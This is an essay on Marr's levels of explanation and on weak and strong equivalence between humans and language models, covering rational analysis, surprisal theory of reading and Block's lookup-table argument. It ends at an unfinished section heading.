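# Levels of explanation in humans and AI systems, and what the same judgment shows about the process behind it

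## Three levels of explanation and two kinds of sameness

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a level of explanation is a kind of question about a system that processes information: what job it does, what procedure it uses, or which physical parts carry out that procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr drew up the best-known set of levels while studying vision. Researchers now use the same levels to compare people with AI systems. The two often give the same answers, but researchers disagree about what this shows.

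Suppose someone asks a person and a language model for the sum of 27 and 35, and both answer 62. (A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives.) Saying that they did the same thing could mean that they only gave the same answer this once, that they would agree on every sum, including sums nobody has tried on them, or that both went through the same steps, adding the 7 and the 5 first and carrying a one. Nobody means that they used the same material, since one has neurons and the other runs on chips. Each meaning needs its own evidence, and Marr's levels are the usual way to distinguish these meanings.

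### Marr's cash register

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that vision researchers had described neurons and written programs for simplified scenes, but had seldom analysed the problem that vision solves. He used a bottle of gas as a comparison. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for every particle, and then show that the large-scale description is consistent with the small-scale one.

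His worked example was the cash register in a supermarket. At the top level, which he called computational, the question is what the register does and why. What it does is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers: 3 and 4 go to 7. The why lies in the shop. Customers and cashiers expect a bill to obey certain rules:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
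- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing.

Marr claimed as a theorem that these rules define addition, so addition is the right thing for a register to compute. Whether the rules do define addition depends on how one reads the third. Imagine a register that cubes every price, adds the cubes and charges the cube root of the result. For one item at $3 and another at $4, it charges about $4.50. A customer who paid for the two separately would pay $7, so this register breaks the rule as shoppers understand it. But Marr labels the rule associativity, which means that grouping makes no difference when the same operation also combines the subtotals. The cubing register satisfies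 that version of the rule, along with the other three rules. The rules single out addition only on the shopper's reading, in which the customer adds the two payments together. The register's purpose therefore determines which function it should compute, provided the purpose is stated in full.

Readers of Marr often keep the "what" of the computational level and drop the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that this loses half of the level, and they give an example from the brain. A group of cells in the brainstem receives signals that code how fast the eye is moving and sends out signals that code where the eye should be. The "what" is that the cells perform mathematical integration, which amounts to keeping a running total of velocity over time. The "why" is that the distance an eye has travelled is the running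 total of its velocity, so a circuit that computed some other function would leave the eyes pointing in the wrong direction. Finding the "why" requires looking at the task and the surroundings, because details about the cells alone would not supply it.

At the middle level, the algorithmic one, one chooses a representation for the numbers and a step-by-step procedure that works on it. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal, for example, and powers of two in binary. The notation also limits the choice of procedure, which is why multiplying in Roman numerals is hard. A cash register typically stores numbers as decimal digits and adds them from right to left, carrying a one whenever a column exceeds nine.

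The bottom level, implementation, consists of the physical parts, such as gears in an old cash register or transistors in a newer one. Marr mentions a working computer that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard procedure for never losing at noughts and crosses.

Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr's three levels are levels of analysis, which all concern the same device. They differ from the levels at which a cell is part of an organ and the organ is part of an animal, since an algorithm is no larger than the transistors that run it.

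### Three ways to add 27 and 35

The sum from the beginning shows that different procedures at the middle level can fit the same description at the top level. Here are three that all give 62.

The first is the school method. You add the right-hand column, where 7 and 5 make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then you add the left-hand column, where 2, 3 and the carried 1 make 6.

The second is to start at 35 and count up by one 27 times (36, 37, 38, and so on to 62). Young children do something similar on their fingers.

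The third is a stored table, where the answer is the entry in the row for 27 and the column for 35. A table for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, which a person or a learning process must have filled in beforehand.

| Procedure | Work for 27 + 35 | What makes the work grow | A typical slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying digits | Two columns, one carry | More digits | 52, from a forgotten carry |
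| Counting up from 35 | 27 counts | A larger number to count off | 61 or 63, from a miscount |
| Stored table | One retrieval | Nothing, as long as the pair is in the table | Any number at all, from a bad entry |

An observer who sees only correct answers to two-digit sums cannot tell whether they came from the school method, counting up, or a lookup table. The three methods differ in the errors they produce, the effort they take, and what happens when the problem changes. For 270 + 350, the school method needs one more column, counting up from 350 takes 270 counts, and the table has no entry.

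In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) treats the way effort grows with the input as part of what defines an algorithm. Total time is weak evidence of which algorithm is running, because it depends on the speed of the machine. But if one process takes the same time for every input, and another's time grows without limit as the input gets longer, they are running different algorithms even if they always give the same answers.

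One algorithm can likewise run on different physical devices, which philosophers call multiple realization. In Marr's own example, a child who carries digits on paper and a register that carries them in transistors may be running the same algorithm. Other cases fall between the same algorithm and a different one. A computer that works in binary writes 27 as 11011 and 35 as 100011, adds column by column from the right, carries twice where the child carries once, and gets 111110, which is 62. Whether it has used the child's algorithm depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes.

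### The level that disputes leave out

In arguments about minds and machines, one side often points to the top level, where the machine does the same job as the mind, and the other to the bottom level, where the two are made of different materials. Both sides can be right, but neither point directly shows whether the mind and the machine follow the same procedure.

One child adds by carrying digits and another by counting up. They have the same kind of brain but use different algorithms. A cash register has no physical parts in common with the first child, yet it uses the same algorithm or something close to it. So whether two systems are made of the same material is poor evidence of whether they use the same procedure. For a person and a language model, the bottom level, the physical material, is hardly in dispute, and anyone can check the answers, while most of the disagreement is about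 the middle level, the algorithm.

Marr had met the problem in his own research. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, which recovers depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Both algorithms had the same computational theory, since they solved the same problem for the same reasons. Experiments on human perception then persuaded Marr that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first. The experiments could distinguish between them because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they reach their limits or lack some of the information they need. Marr gave a similar answer to the complaint that brains work in parallel and computers work one step at a time, replying that this is only a difference of algorithm.

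Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that the middle level adds anything once the neural details are known. Bechtel and Shagrir respond that the same patterns of organization recur in systems with very different parts. For example, two components that suppress each other behave as a switch over a broad range of conditions. The switch needs a strong signal to turn on, then stays on until the signal drops well below the level that triggered it. Biologists found this pattern in gene regulation, but anything else whose parts were related in the same way would also behave as a switch. Someone who knew only the chemistry of one such switch could simulate it without understanding why it behaves like the others.

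### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call the two main kinds of sameness weak and strong equivalence. In Pylyshyn's sense, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs with the same algorithm and the same basic operations.

Even the weaker relation asks for more than a run of matching answers. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It looks as if it simply repeats its input. For 6, however, it returns 126, because the function it computes is

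(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For each of the first five inputs, one of the brackets is zero, so the output is n. A system that repeats its input would agree with this computer on all five without being weakly equivalent to it. Weak equivalence requires agreement on every input, and testers only ever see some of them.

Suppose instead that the programmer ended the formula with (2n − n) where the observer had assumed a plain n. The outputs now agree for every number, but the steps still differ, since one program doubles n and subtracts n and the other does not. Flanagan was inclined to accept both descriptions as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses about the states the machine passes through, and at most one of them is true. On his definition, two processes are strongly equivalent only if every intermediate state of one has exactly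 one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first moves from one state to the next, the second moves between the counterparts. He adds that any computable function can be computed in indefinitely many ways, so weak equivalence always leaves many possible processes.

Buller argues against simply picking the most economical candidate, citing a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, and two seconds later they had to judge whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, which suggested that they were scanning. An efficient scan would stop when it found the digit, but the digit's position made no difference to the time, as though people always scanned to the end. If the brain is inefficient in such a small task, the efficiency of a process is poor evidence that the brain uses it in larger ones.

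The clause about basic operations is the harder part of Pylyshyn's definition. Any procedure must eventually break down into steps that the system performs directly, without a further procedure inside them. Pylyshyn calls the set of these steps the functional architecture. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, repeats his comparison of this architecture to the manual of a programming language. The architecture determines which instructions are available, and every program must be built from those.

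Two people both add 27 and 35 in columns. One remembers that 7 and 5 make 12, while the other counts it out on her fingers. Their written work looks identical, but what may be a single step for the first is a loop for the second, and the loop takes longer for 7 and 9 than for 7 and 2. Under Pylyshyn's test, two programs can still count as equivalent if a fixed run of steps in one corresponds to a single, more powerful step in the other, but not if that single step corresponds to a loop whose length depends on the input, because the effort then varies in a way that a single fixed step cannot reproduce. He regards passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. His second test is that a basic operation should not change with what a person believes or wants; if it does, some further reasoning must be going on inside it.

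Pylyshyn argues that psychologists can establish more than a match in behaviour, even though behaviour is all they have to go on, because it comes in different kinds. A model has to produce the solution to a problem, while response times and what people report as they think aloud are evidence about how they reached it. A program that printed the right answer and an accurate forecast of a person's response time would fit all the data, but it would not be a model of the person's thinking unless the forecast resulted from the way the program worked out the answer.

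*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) equates weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level, and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence with agreement at the algorithmic level. This is a good first approximation, though weak equivalence covers only what a system computes, while Marr's computational level also covers why. Two systems can compute the same function for quite different reasons.

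The same paper then gives "strong equivalence" a new and looser meaning. Its authors think it unlikely that a language model and a brain run the same algorithm, and they see no need for it. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence", and call two systems strongly equivalent to the extent that their activity shares seven features:

- trying things and revising them
- returning to the same material over time
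- tolerating uncertainty
- responding to resistance from the material
- judging which problems are worth the effort
- answering to other people
- being changed by the practice

This may be a sensible way to compare a scientist's year of work with an AI agent's. But it barely applies to a problem like 27 + 35, and two systems could share all seven features while running unrelated algorithms. Only Pylyshyn's meaning of strong equivalence concerns whether two systems use the same procedure, so readers need to check which meaning is intended when a work from 2026 or later claims strong equivalence.

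The older distinction is already useful for describing current systems. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models built for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues class it as weakly equivalent to human cognition at most, partly because its predictions often still match people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. People in the original experiments based their choices on what the instructions meant, so Centaur seems to reach many of the same choices through a different process.

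### What the levels pick out in a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The numbers that the units pass on are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay the same in ordinary use.

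Developers choose a training objective, which scores how well the network is doing, and an automatic procedure sets the weights by making repeated small adjustments that improve the score. For a language model, the main objective is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the training text contains "27 + 35 = 62", the network scores well by giving 62 a high probability after the equals sign. Developers usually follow this with further training that gives higher scores to answers that people prefer or that a checker finds correct.

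Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's levels to these systems. They place the weights and units at the implementation level. The hardware underneath matters less than one might expect, because the same weights can run on different chips. The algorithmic level concerns what the activations represent and the steps the network takes from a question to an answer. In older AI programs, one could read the rules in the code, but a network's steps are produced by training and have to be found afterwards. The training objective doesn't require a particular method, so a network could do arithmetic by carrying digits, consulting something like a stored table, or using a method not taught in schools.

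At the computational level, Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, reasoning that people defined it explicitly and so understand it well. On this account, the model's 62 is right for a different reason than the register's. Addition is right for the register because of what customers expect of a bill. For the model, 62 is right because it is the likely continuation of the text, and most text gives the correct answer after a sum. Where the text contains errors or too few examples, the likely continuation can differ from the correct answer. Even at the computational level, the objective doesn't settle which function the finished network computes. It describes what training rewarded, and the network may compute addition for short numbers and some other function for numbers longer than any in its training data. The same difficulty arose with the sixth input to Flanagan's computer.

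Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation while it adds 27 and 35, which nobody can do with a human brain. But the recording is a very long list of numbers, and they still have to work out the algorithm from it. The weights of many leading systems never leave the company that trained them, so outsiders can study only the systems' behaviour, much as psychologists did before they could record brain activity.

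## The case for explaining behaviour by the problem it solves

Marr compared studying vision to studying bird flight. He argued that nobody could understand how birds fly by looking only at feathers, because the shape of feathers and wings makes sense only to someone who already knows some aerodynamics. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use the example to distinguish explaining why birds can fly at all, through the general principles of lift, from explaining how feathers, muscles and bones work together to produce lift.

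The aerodynamic explanation covers every bird, because every bird has to produce enough lift to carry its weight. It doesn't distinguish birds that flap from birds that soar. Ku and colleagues put flapping and soaring at the algorithmic level, as different solutions to the same problem. If a person and a language model resemble each other the way a sparrow and an albatross do, one theory of the problem could explain the behaviour of both, even though their procedures differ.

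### Rational analysis

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a method, which he called rational analysis. A researcher specifies what a person is trying to achieve, what the environment is like and what limits the person faces. The researcher derives the best possible behaviour from these assumptions and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

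Forgetting is an example. Suppose that finding a memory when you need it is worth 10 units of effort, and that checking any stored memory takes 1 unit. Checking a memory is then worthwhile only if the chance that you need it is more than 1 in 10. The chance may be that high for a phone number you used this morning, but it almost certainly isn't for the number of a hotel you rang once, five years ago. So an ideal memory would stop bringing up old and rarely used items, and forgetting them would be part of a good solution. Without referring to neurons or to how the search through memory works, the analysis also predicts that people should forget things at about the rate at which their surroundings stop calling for them.

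Many rational analyses use Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a degree of belief given new evidence. Griffiths and colleagues warn that readers easily confuse two uses of the rule. A researcher can use it to define the best answer to a problem, or can propose it as the procedure that people follow. For example, a doctor whose diagnoses agree with Bayes' rule may reach them without calculating any probabilities.

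*The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) quotes Anderson as writing in 1991 that all mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription "are the same". Taken literally, this makes weak equivalence the only kind that matters. Explaining behaviour by the problem it solves is attractive because the choice among the many possible mechanisms for a behaviour can look arbitrary. A problem seems less arbitrary, because researchers can study the environment without assuming anything about what goes on inside people's heads.

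### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues apply this approach to an old dispute about whether human thought is symbolic. A symbolic system, such as logic or a programming language, uses explicit rules to build complex expressions from simple parts. Much of the evidence that people think symbolically came from how they combine ideas, produce new ones and learn from few examples.

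In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". This ability to recombine familiar parts is called compositionality. A symbolic system has it by design, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the neural networks of the time lacked it. They made a similar argument from productivity, the ability to handle new structures, such as "He believes that she knows that it's raining".

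The argument from fast learning concerns inductive biases, meaning anything that leads a learner to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose someone says that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and asks for another. A learner who offers "3,4 -> 5" is probably thinking of the number line, while one who offers "3,4 -> 3" may be matching characters. People generalize well from very few examples, and until recently only models with built-in symbols could reproduce how they do it.

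Neural networks now show all three abilities to some degree. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Researchers have also improved fast learning and compositionality through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems and so gets better at learning new ones. Some of these networks match people more closely than purely symbolic models, which are too systematic to capture the rough heuristics people rely on.

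Griffiths and colleagues argue from this that the three abilities no longer show that people use a symbolic algorithm. Symbols are still useful one level up, for describing the problem the algorithm solves. Networks acquired these abilities from text, computer code and mathematics, which all come from symbolic systems, and people also grow up surrounded by such systems. Grammar would then describe the problem a speaker solves, roughly as aerodynamics describes the problem a bird solves when it flies.

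This is weaker evidence about human brains than it may seem. Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that networks match people in coherence, truthfulness or inductive biases. They point out that language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on the smaller amount are much less capable. Their main conclusion is that anyone who claims the human mind uses a symbolic algorithm needs new evidence. They also suggest that networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate symbolic systems. This claim is bolder, and behaviour can give it only limited support, because their own argument implies that compositional behaviour can't establish whether people use a symbolic algorithm or a network-like one.

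The argument also assumes that the networks aren't symbolic inside. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that training might have built symbolic machinery out of the numerical units, which would make a language model another symbolic system rather than a counterexample. Researchers have found components in language models that copy items from the input almost regardless of what those items are, which looks like an operation on symbols. But a group of components that identifies the right person in one kind of sentence can stop working after a small change in syntax. Griffiths and colleagues expect language models to fall somewhere between fully symbolic and not symbolic at all.

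### Predicting differences from the training objective

The same approach can predict differences between people and machines, because systems that developed under different pressures may behave differently even on the same task. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), which Ku and colleagues summarize. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.

Bayes' rule shows what to expect from a system that developers have trained in this way:

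P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits a given answer, and the second measures how common that answer is in text. When the task is to count the letters in a list, the second factor shouldn't matter, because the list either has 29 letters or it doesn't. But suppose the network's count is uncertain, so that the first factor is only twice as large for 29 as for 30, and 30 is ten times as common in text. The odds then favour 30 by five to one. If the count of 29 were certain, the first factor would be zero for 30, and it wouldn't matter how common 30 was.

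The experiments supported this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time if it was an unlikely sequence of words. A person counting one letter at a time may lose her place, but she has no reason to lose it more often at 29 than at 30.

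These figures come from older models. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. McCoy and colleagues' analysis suggests that this should help with counting, because numbering the letters along the way leaves less uncertainty about the total, so the popularity of 30 affects the answer less. Ku and colleagues report a related effect in choices between gambles. Language models that reasoned step by step chose almost entirely by expected value. Without the reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. So two models with the same training objective can differ in how close they come to the best behaviour, depending on the steps they take before answering.

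### Which problem a language model solves

A rational analysis depends on choosing the right problem, and a language model has several candidates. Ku and colleagues begin with next-token prediction, but a user who asks for a count poses a different problem, and later training rewards something else again. For a list of 29 letters, "30" may be a reasonable prediction about text, but it is the wrong count, and a training stage that checks answers would penalize it.

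Ku and colleagues use more than one standard. They judge GPT-4 against next-token prediction when it counts letters, and against probability theory when it estimates how likely events are. In probability theory, for example, the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules of this kind, much as people's do. Whether this counts as failure depends on which problem the researcher assigns to the model. The estimates are errors if the problem is to judge probabilities, but they may be exactly right if the problem is to continue text by people who make such errors.

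A defender of the approach can answer that the candidate problems lead to different predictions. Researchers could keep a task's difficulty fixed and vary only how common the correct answer is in text. A system that solves the user's problem should do equally well each time, while a text predictor should do better on the common answers. On that test, GPT-4 did better on the common answers, as a text predictor would. But a model that has gone through several kinds of training may behave like a text predictor on some tasks and not on others, in which case researchers can't tell from its developers' stated objective which problem explains a given answer.

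### How much optimality rules out

Love has a more general complaint, which he first made with Matt Jones in 2011. He argues that the search for optimal behaviour rules out too little, because researchers assume rationality and seldom test it. When a rational account fails, they can change their assumptions about the goal or the environment until the account fits.

The forgetting example has this weakness. If people turned out to forget more than the calculation predicts, a researcher could restore the match by raising the assumed effort of checking a memory from 1 unit to 2, or by assuming that people's surroundings change faster. Unless she has evidence for the effort or the rate of change other than the memory data, she could make the analysis fit almost any amount of forgetting.

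Love adds that theorists who look only at the environment ignore evidence that could narrow their options, including response times, brain imaging and much of what psychologists know about child development. He also doesn't think that appealing to evolution helps much. Natural selection can only modify animals that already exist, every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, and a mechanism's use of time and energy matters as well as its results.

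The usual reply is to build human limits into the analysis. For example, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro studied how people sort objects into categories. The fully rational solution weighs every possible grouping, but a version that considers only a sample of the groupings describes people better. Love accepts that such models fit, but he doubts that limited capacity explains enough. In some learning and decision tasks, people with more capacity or sophistication do worse. Ageing, brain injury and childhood also affect thinking in different ways, and varying only the number of samples is unlikely to capture those differences.

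He prefers to start from the algorithm. In one study, he and his colleagues used SUSTAIN, a model of how people learn categories by forming clusters of similar items. They fitted it to the choices of people learning a rule with exceptions. The model computes how strongly it recognizes an item and how much it corrects itself after feedback. Both quantities tracked activity in the medial temporal lobes, a brain region involved in memory. A description of the best behaviour contains no such internal quantities, so brain data can't test it in the same way.

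### Surprisal and the reading of sentences

Research on reading is a good test of these arguments, because a theory about the problem that readers solve has dominated it for two decades. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word depends on how unexpected the word is in its context:

difficulty of a word ∝ −log P(word | context)

The quantity on the right is the word's surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. John Hale proposed the idea in 2001, using probabilities from an explicit grammar, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. Researchers now mostly take the probabilities from language models. The formula contains only the word and its context, so its defenders consider it neutral about how readers mentally represent a sentence.

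The theory has broadly held up. People read unlikely words more slowly, and researchers have found this in many languages and in large datasets. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2026), Futrell and Mahowald argued that linguists can learn much from language models, including about how people process sentences.

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, replied that psycholinguists had attempted a similar project in the 1960s, when they tried to predict the difficulty of a whole sentence from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. Some of the results survived, but the theory as a whole became a standard example of what not to do. Nair and Phillips think language models have revived this kind of project with much better measurements. They accept that predictability matters.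 But in a language model every effect of predictability comes from probabilities, and decades of experiments suggest that this may not be true of people.

Nair and Phillips also list cases where language models' probabilities don't match human behaviour. The models don't properly reproduce how people react when a sentence swaps who did what to whom. They also differ from people on some linguistic illusions, which are faulty sentences that sound fine at first, and they fail to predict how much difficult syntax slows readers down. Nair and Phillips would rather model the process itself, and one of their candidates is predictive coding, a theory of brain function in which higher stages of processing predict the activity of lower ones and use the errors to adjust. A recent model of this type predicts ordinary reading data about as well as language models of a similar size.

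### Three networks with similar predictions

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, looked at where the probabilities come from. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences for which earlier researchers had collected people's guesses at the next word, such as "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest" for "He hated bees and feared encountering a". They compared these guesses with the probabilities from three networks of roughly equal size. GPT-2 and Pythia learned to predict the next token from the preceding ones, while RoBERTa learned to fill in gaps using the text on both sides.

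All three networks' probabilities correlated with the human guesses. Pythia's correlated most strongly, at 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between GPT-2's and Pythia's probabilities was much higher, at 0.92.

A network of this kind processes its input in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which shows which words the network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In Pythia the probability of the human guesses rose gradually from layer to layer, but in GPT-2 and RoBERTa it changed sharply at the end. The top predictions differed too. Pythia's were mostly strings of brackets and punctuation in the early layers. RoBERTa's started as words, became fragments and punctuation in the middle layers, and then became words again. GPT-2's were mostly common words for most of the layers.

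Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers can't treat the networks as interchangeable. Someone who picks the network that best fits human data also picks an algorithm, usually without giving a reason. The evidence that the algorithms differ is suggestive, but the logit lens has a known weakness, which is that it decodes every layer with a decoder trained for the last one. Pythia also uses separate tables to turn words into activations and activations back into words, while the other two networks use a single table for both. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this difference explains Pythia's strange early guesses. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how the networks encode their intermediate results rather than from the steps they take.

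It is also unclear how much a difference in algorithm counts against a theory about the problem, since such a theory allows for many algorithms. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, objects that the same complaint would count against any attempt to measure a computational-level theory, since every measurement uses some algorithm. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that their target is the use of black boxes, systems that nobody understands well enough to say what their probabilities encode. Cotterell answers that they never define a black box in a way that includes a language model but excludes a grammar with probabilities attached.

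Their most telling example comes from Natural Stories, a popular collection of reading times that more than 120 papers cite, and has little to do with layers. In 2025 its maintainers announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were off by one position, so researchers had been matching words with the times for neighbouring words. Surprisal had predicted those times well, and researchers had taken the good fit as support for it. Readers may still be processing one word when they reach the next, which could explain some of the success. But a theory about the effort each word takes should have done noticeably badly when the times belonged to other words.

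### A language model for every pattern of difficulty

Cotterell's own objection is a proof that for almost any pattern of reading difficulty, there is a language model whose surprisal matches it. This model assigns each possible next word a probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the word's difficulty.

Suppose only three words can follow a certain context, and their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3.

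| Difficulty d | e^(−d) | Probability | Surprisal (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.59, and surprisal theory allows a constant shift like this in each context. If the difficulties were reversed, so that the most ordinary word took the longest to read, the same recipe would give another language model that fits just as well. The proof needs only a mild condition, which holds as long as the difficulty of reaching the end of a sentence has an upper limit. So the claim that difficulty follows surprisal under some language model or other rules out practically nothing.

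Futrell and Mahowald report that critics of language models in linguistics had already made a looser version of this complaint, comparing neural networks with epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to describe planetary motion. Enough epicycles can trace any path, so their success revealed nothing about how planets move. One answer is that networks learn some things more easily than others. Kallini and colleagues altered English in ways that no human language would allow, and every altered version they tested was harder for a language model to learn than ordinary English. This is a fair reply about learning, but it doesn't help surprisal theory, because Cotterell's proof requires only that a suitable language model exists, however hard it might be to train.

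Surprisal theory therefore needs an independent reason for using one language model over another, and rational analysis offers one. Readers predict best if their expectations match the statistics of the language, so the right model should be the one that best captures a large body of text. It follows that better language models should predict reading times better, a risky prediction that held for some years. But in 2023 Oh and Schuler found that the fit improved with model size only up to a point, beyond which larger models did worse. Later work found the same in four model families and four reading datasets.

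Cotterell takes these results to refute the assumption that readers' expectations match the text that models learn from. He allows that the assumption might hold for a different body of text, such as everyday conversation. There is also evidence that the middle layers of large models predict reading times well, although the prediction about the models' final probabilities still fails.

Defenders of rational analysis can say that readers predict as well as their limited memories allow. Cotterell welcomes this answer, provided that researchers specify the limits in advance and on independent grounds. Otherwise they can blame every failure on some limit, much as Love had feared. Hahn and colleagues came close to meeting this condition in 2022. They assumed that a reader can retain only part of the preceding text, and worked out which words to keep to make the following ones as predictable as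 possible. For sentences with one clause nested inside another, their model's predictions differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal, and three experiments supported the new predictions. However, the model still took its word probabilities from GPT-2, and nobody had shown that these resemble a reader's expectations.

Surprisal badly underestimates how much readers slow down at garden-path sentences, which lead them to expect the wrong structure. Yoshida and colleagues took a different approach to this in 2026, training language models further on the reading times for such sentences until surprisal reproduced the slowdown. Cotterell compares this to the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers postulated to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit and never found. Astronomers had discovered Neptune by the same kind of reasoning, but in that case they used the theory to predict where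 the planet would be and found it there. Hahn and colleagues' model likewise made predictions that could have failed. The extra training mainly shows that some language model can fit the slowdown, which the proof already guarantees.

### Sharks, dolphins and language models

Futrell and Mahowald answered their critics in April 2026, before Cotterell's paper and *surprisal is Not a Theory* came out. They were replying to Nair and Phillips and to the linguist Philip Resnik, who had imagined aliens that learn human language by reading everything ever written. Resnik saw no reason to expect the mechanisms in the aliens' heads to correspond to ours, pointing out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes.

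In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) grant that researchers must say which level they are explaining and what evidence bears on it. They expect more convergence between people and language models than Resnik does, but they argue that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks even if the two animals' mechanisms had nothing in common. The dolphins would find out which parts of their own method are necessary for catching prey, whether some more abstract description covers both animals, and whether the two methods lead to different hunting behaviour.

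This is a good case for studying language models, and it fits the function-first view well, since the dolphins would be learning what catching prey requires. But it mostly doesn't answer the complaint from Nair and Phillips, who want to know what a reader's mind does between one word and the next. A dolphin that had studied only sharks would still know very little about how dolphins use echoes.

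## The case that matching outputs reveal little about process

Nair and Phillips complained that language models match human readers imperfectly. Several philosophers and psychologists have made a more radical objection, which applies even to a perfect match. They have argued that if a person and a machine gave the same answer to every question anyone could ask them, the answers would still reveal little about the process that produced them.

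The best-known test of such a match is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Richardson and colleagues point out that the test checks only for weak equivalence, since the judge sees only the replies.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test from memory. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies in character, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds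 the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, continuing this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine is a conversational version of the stored table for sums, and he thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and stored it. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but you can't judge from them how well he plays. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

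Psychologism doesn't imply that only human-like processing counts as thinking, and Block rejects that much stronger claim. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do. Psychologists on both sides then discover that the two species process information differently. For example, one species might reason directly with sentences of its everyday language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument requires only that one kind of process rules out intelligence, and his example is the lookup table. So on his view, working differently from a brain wouldn't by itself count against a language model. It would matter whether the model lacks whatever the table lacks, and Block admits that he can't say exactly what that is. He calls it "richness"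 of information processing and suggests that it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, regardless of its inner workings. If so, the machine isn't an example of intelligent behaviour produced by an unintelligent process. But this argument works only if the conversation has a flaw that the programmers couldn't have fixed by storing better responses, and Block allows them unlimited time and skill.

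### How big the table would have to be

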